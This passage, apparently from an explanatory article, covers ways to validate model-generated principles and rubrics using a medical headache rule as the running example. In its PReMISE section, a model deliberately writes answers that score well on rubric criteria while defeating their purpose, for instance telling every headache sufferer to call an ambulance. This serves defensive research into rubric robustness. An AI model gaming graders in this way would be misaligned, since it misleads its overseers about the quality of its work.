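The revised skills that Tao and colleagues tested are an example of the first use, since they were useful whether or not the model had worked that way before writing them down. But a developer auditing a model wants an accurate description of any bad rule it follows, and a wise principle that the model doesn't follow would hide the problem.

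Advice can help a model without working the way its author intended. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), a rubric with six criteria raised a small judge model's accuracy from 63.8 to 66.8%. But the similarity between the weights in its verdicts and the target weights the researchers had fitted fell slightly, from 58.9 to 54.2% on their measure. The gain in accuracy was therefore not evidence that the judge now weighed things as intended.

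The last use in the table would replace the knowledge engineer. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of physicians' decisions and then asks it what makes a good decision. The model may have learned the physicians' skill but answer with textbook advice it could have given before the training. That advice may be sound, but it would contain nothing from the physicians' decisions, and if the model had to follow it strictly, it might make worse decisions than it did without the advice.

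## How to validate generated principles

A principle can be good advice even if the model that wrote it doesn't follow it, so a developer has to test the advice itself. Suppose a model writes this principle for a medical chatbot: "If the user has a sudden, severe headache, tell them to get emergency care. For any other headache, suggest rest and a common painkiller."

The first sentence of this invented principle is right, because a sudden, severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain. But following the second sentence would mean sending a patient with a headache, a fever and a stiff neck to bed, when those symptoms can mean meningitis. The available tests range from checks of the text alone to follow-up of real patients, and they differ a lot in how likely they are to catch this mistake.

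### Checking the text

ONCOCIN, an expert system at Stanford, advised physicians on cancer patients who were on experimental treatment plans. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program that checked its rules for four faults:

- conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but give different results
- redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result
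- subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other always applies whenever it does
- a missing rule: a situation calls for a decision, but no rule supplies one

The checker gathered all the rules that set one value in one context, such as the dose of a drug within a particular chemotherapy. It listed every condition those rules mentioned and made a table of all the combinations. The rules for one drug, Cytoxan, depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Of the eight combinations, two had no rule. The checker also found one pair of conflicting rules and one redundant pair.

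Only a conflict was certain to be an error. A combination might have no rule because it was impossible, such as a pregnant man. An expert might also have added a narrower rule on purpose to give a conclusion more weight. The checker therefore displayed possible faults and let an expert decide. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it could run before the system was ready for test cases. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, built for Lockheed's expert systems, that also looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

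The headache principle would pass this check. It has two conditions, sudden and severe, which make four combinations. The first sentence covers one and "any other headache" covers the rest, so the table has no gaps. Fever isn't in the table because it isn't in the principle. This kind of checker can find gaps only among conditions that somebody has written down, and a catch-all clause hides even those gaps.

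Most generated principles also lack the fixed list of values that such a table needs. A language model can check them for the same faults, but there is no guarantee that it will try every combination. It would probably notice that "suggest a common painkiller" conflicts with another principle against recommending ibuprofen to people on blood thinners. It is also worth checking rubrics for redundancy, because two criteria that reward the same advice count it twice. Suwa and colleagues warned of this double counting in expert systems that added up evidence.

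### Consistent interpretation

"Sudden" and "severe" have no thresholds, so judge models may apply them differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured such disagreement on principles already in use. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and had five judge models decide whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half the conversations. For two rules, including one that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%.

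These figures are less bad than they sound, because a single dissenter was enough to break unanimity. If each of the five judges independently departed from the usual reading only 13% of the time, they would still disagree in half the conversations. But most developers use one judge, and 13% is a high error rate for a single judge.

Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or according to its purpose, usually reduced disagreement, although the best instruction depended on the rule. The researchers also tried rewording rules. One judge model applied a rule under 12 interpretive instructions, and a smaller model rewrote the rule to bring the 12 verdicts closer together. Their disagreement score is 0 when all 12 verdicts match, about 0.41 when a single verdict differs, and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. A rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery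 and cruelty averaged 0.265 on 5,000 conversations. The reworded rule, that answers must "not promote or condone" them, averaged 0.027.

Most of the seven people who compared the two versions of the rule saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new version does differ substantially. A pancake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so judges can reasonably disagree about whether it complies with the original rule. It plainly complies with the new one, and so would a neutral essay on torture. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still expresses its author's intent. Similarly, if a developer replaced "sudden" with "reaches its worst within a minute" in a principle about headaches, judges would agree more often, but the principle would no longer cover a patient whose headache took five minutes to peak.

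A judge can also contradict itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every try at every variant. Much of that drop is to be expected, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The test is also harsher than most text-only judging would be, because the researchers built each group from a question that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

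The design is easy to copy for a written principle. A developer could describe the same headache patient in four ways, such as "the worst pain of my life, out of nowhere" and "fine one second, clutching my head the next", and have the judge score the same answer several times under each description. They should also include near misses, such as a headache that built up over two days, so that a judge can't pass by treating every headache as an emergency.

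Even perfect consistency would not help the patient with meningitis, because every judge could apply the second sentence in exactly the same way.

### Cases with independent answers

Software engineers call checks like these verification. *Expert System Verification and Validation* quotes an earlier paper's definition of the term, "building the system right". To find out whether the advice is right for patients, a developer needs cases with known answers. The answers shouldn't come from the model that wrote the principle or from the people whose preferences it was meant to summarise, since either could share the principle's mistakes. For headaches, hospital records are better because they show what each patient turned out to have.

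*From Structure to Validity* (2026) shows why validation needs answers from an independent source as well as separate cases. It screens generated criteria on six sample answers per question and keeps those answers out of the final evaluation, so the criteria aren't fitted to the test. But the same model writes the rubrics and judges with them. If that model wrongly believed that meningitis always starts with a rash, it could write the mistake into a criterion and then grade answers by it, and only an answer from a source other than the model would expose the error.

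A principle that passes every case in a small test may still fail often. If it fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so a test with no failures gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

| Independent cases, all without failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
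|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

MYCIN missed no treatable organism in its ten meningitis cases, but a program that missed one in every four similar patients would have had about a 6% chance of doing the same. If a program makes no errors in 50 cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 6%. A single failure in 50 raises that limit to about 9%. Both limits assume that the cases are independent and drawn from the population of interest. Fifty rewordings of five patients' stories are closer to five cases than to fifty. R1's 50 correct orders don't support the 6% limit, because McDermott had corrected the program on those same orders.

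Random sampling works badly for rare dangers. If one headache conversation in 100 involves a dangerous cause, a random sample of 300 would contain about three, and a principle that mishandled all three could still score 99%. The developer should instead collect, for example, 300 dangerous cases and 300 ordinary ones and report the two failure rates separately. If the principle fails in 10% of the dangerous cases and 2% of the ordinary ones, the overall rate, weighted by how common each kind is, would be 2.1%, which obscures the much higher failure rate in dangerous cases.

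How the developer finds the dangerous cases also matters. Searching the records for "sudden, severe headache" would return patients the principle already covers, while searching by final diagnosis would also return patients with meningitis, and the principle would fail on many of them. This is the first test that would very probably catch the mistake.

When there is no outcome to check a principle against, the answer key may just be somebody's opinion, and a principle that fails the test may be better than the key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) asked people questions from existing tests that gave each question one official answer. They agreed with the official answers 88% of the time on simple ethical questions, 72% on moral permissibility, and only 45% on social support, where guessing would give 50%.

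### Blinded expert review

When there is no data on outcomes, expert judgement is the next best standard, and MYCIN's evaluation is still a good model for collecting it. Physicians could rate chatbot answers without knowing whether each was written with the generated principle, a principle from other physicians, or no principle.

At least two physicians should judge each answer, because experts can apply the same rubric differently. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 graders in computing education who used the same rubric and had almost no reliable agreement. It also cites research on a British clinical examination in which the strictness of individual examiners changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

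Reporting only the percentage of answers on which reviewers agree can hide their disagreement about which answers are bad. Suppose two physicians each accept 88 of 100 answers about headaches. They both accept 80 and both reject 4, so they agree on 84. But two people who each accepted 88% of answers at random would agree on about 79. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the physicians achieved, here (84 − 79)/(100 − 79), or 0.24. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These physicians agree that most answers are fine, but of the 20 answers that at least one of them rejected, they both rejected only 4.

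Before they see the principle, reviewers should also write down what they would advise. A physician who lists the warning signs of a dangerous headache from memory will almost certainly include a fever with a stiff neck, but may approve a principle that omits it if asked only whether the principle is accurate.

### Removing or reversing a principle

A principle can pass all these tests without affecting the chatbot's behaviour. A developer can check for an effect by running the same cases with the principle, without it, and with an altered version that calls for different behaviour. MYCIN's builders similarly recorded how each set of rule changes affected the advice on stored cases.

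Here are three invented sets of results, showing how often the chatbot recommends emergency care for a sudden, severe headache:

| Without the principle | With it | With it reversed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 20% | The principle improves the advice |
| 95% | 95% | 20% | The chatbot follows the principle but didn't need it |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | The chatbot ignores the principle, or rejects the reversed version |

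The third row is ambiguous because a well-trained model may refuse to tell someone with a possible brain haemorrhage to stay at home. The developer could avoid this problem by making a harmless alteration, such as changing "suggest rest" to "suggest a walk", and checking whether the advice for ordinary headaches changes.

This test is easy to run when the principle is in the chatbot's prompt. If the developer used the principle in training, they have to train a second model without it, and probably several models of each kind, because training runs differ by chance. If a principle makes no difference, its author shouldn't get credit for the chatbot's good advice, but the principle may still be worth keeping because it might matter with another model or in a case the test didn't include.

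### Auditing rubrics automatically

A developer with thousands of criteria can't review each one this carefully, so researchers have started to automate parts of the work. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit general rubrics in four ways:

1. For structure, three models vote on whether each criterion measures one thing, avoids contradicting itself, can be assessed from the answer and its context, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope.
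2. For reliability, they compare the scores of three judge models, repeat one judge's verdicts five times, and reword each criterion.
3. For fit to preferences, they measure whether a judge using the rubric picks the answers people preferred.
4. For resistance to manipulation, one model writes 500 answers per criterion that are meant to score well while defeating its purpose. A judge scores them, and another model decides which of the high-scoring answers really are exploits.

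An answer can exploit the headache principle by overusing the advice it rewards. If a criterion rewards recommending emergency care for a sudden, severe headache, an answer that tells everybody with any headache to call an ambulance gets full marks. Roy and colleagues repair such criteria by adding clauses that, for example, limit when a criterion applies or describe what not to reward. They accept an edit only if it lowers the exploit rate on separate development data without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount.

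One study compared its own rubrics, which a model extracted from preference data, with rubrics from five other methods: Inverse Constitutional AI, *Auto-Rubric*, AutoRule, CritiQ and AgentEval. Agreement between judges is on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Source of the rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Exploit rate | Accuracy on preferences |
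|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, first version | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired against exploits | 4.39 | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, selected for preferences | 3.83 | 0.50 | 43.2% | 68.6% |

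No rubric was best on every measure, and a good result on one measure was a poor guide to the others. AutoRule's rubric had by far the worst structure but predicted preferences about as well as any other. The judges agreed quite well on the Inverse Constitutional AI rubrics, even though these were the easiest to exploit. PReMISE reports improvements in exploit rate and accuracy, but no single version of its rubric achieved both.

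The exploit rates are rough estimates. Three people checked the exploits that the verifying model had flagged, and a majority of them confirmed only 72.7%. A stronger attacker might also find exploits this one missed. With the smallest of the three judges, the version selected for preferences did worse than no rubric.

The structural check looks at each criterion separately, so unlike ONCOCIN's checker, it wouldn't detect two criteria that conflict. No part of the audit compares criteria with medical facts. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as safety requirements. They also say they haven't tested what happens when a model trains on the repaired rubrics. The headache principle is a safety requirement. If people preferred a reassuring answer to one that sent them to hospital, selecting for preferences would count against the half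 of the principle that is right.

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different problem, choosing a short list of criteria from a large pool. The method first drops criteria that judge models apply inconsistently. If all the judges agree on a criterion in *k* of *n* answers, its score is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the strictest setting keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. A criterion with agreement on 17 of 20 answers scores 18/22, or 0.82, and stays. One with agreement on two of two scores only 0.75 and is dropped, because two answers are too little evidence.

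They then use item response theory, a method that exam designers use to choose questions. It gives each chatbot an ability θ and each criterion a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the criterion separates strong chatbots from weak ones. The probability that a chatbot meets the criterion is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

and the information the criterion provides about that chatbot is *a*²P(1 − P). With *a* = 1, a criterion that the chatbot has an even chance of meeting provides 0.25 units of information, while one it meets 95% of the time provides about 0.05. The program adds criteria one at a time, favouring those that are informative about levels of ability the list doesn't yet cover well. On financial decision tasks, it needed 49 criteria to rank 15 systems in nearly the same order as a separate half of the pool did, whereas random selection needed 131.

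This saves a lot of judging, but it is a poor way to choose safety criteria. Nearly every current chatbot would probably send someone with a sudden, severe headache to hospital. If every chatbot in the test did, the program would drop the criterion because it would not distinguish between them, but a developer would urgently want to know if the next version failed it. The researchers recognise that the expected harm of a violation should count in safety tasks, but they leave selecting criteria that way to future work.

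The evidence for the first step is also mixed. On legal tasks with human labels, dropping inconsistent criteria raised the judges' agreement with people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. Some improvement is expected because the filter removes criteria that are hard to apply. But agreement among the judges correlated only weakly with agreement with people (0.13). The correlation was 0.56 to 0.59 on financial tasks, where the reference labels came from another model. The judges also marked criteria as met 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. If all the judges are too lenient in the same way, a filter based on their agreement can't detect it. The filter also needs at least three judges, and it brought no gain on HealthBench, where the researchers had only two.

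Chen and colleagues also tested whether the program's task labels mattered. The program labels each task, for example as high-risk or creative, and scores it accordingly. When they deliberately mislabelled 30% of tasks, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 94.9 to 84.0 points. So the labels affected the scores, but a wider gap isn't necessarily more accurate. On the financial tasks, the label-based scoring matched a human ranking of the systems exactly as well as plain yes-or-no scoring did.

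The researchers state that consistent application is necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion, and that their method can't add a quality missing from the original pool. It would keep or drop the headache principle without adding anything about fever.

### Monitored use

Some failures appear only in use, because nobody thought to collect the cases that would have revealed them. A reporting form helps, as Digital found when its plants started reporting faults in R1's configurations. But a chatbot's users are less able to spot errors than assembly plant staff, who could see that a cable didn't fit. If a chatbot tells someone with meningitis to take a painkiller and go to bed, they may never connect getting worse with that advice. Someone sent to hospital needlessly may just feel relieved and not report the error.

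Developers therefore also need to review a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained, and follow up some patients' outcomes with their consent. If physicians review 300 randomly chosen headache conversations in a month and find no failures, the same 3/*n* bound means that month's failure rate was probably below about 1%, counting only failures that physicians can recognize from a conversation. Physicians should also review extra conversations that mention unusual symptoms, and developers should add every confirmed failure to the stored cases that a revised principle has to pass.

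The developer should record which guideline or study supports each principle, to make it easier to find the affected principles when medical advice changes. If physicians stopped recommending a common painkiller for some group of patients, the second sentence of the headache principle would need retesting even if its wording still looked fine. The developer would also need to check the stored answers, because grading against outdated ones would mark the new advice as wrong. Replacing the judge model or chatbot is another reason to retest, since the new one may interpret the same sentence differently.
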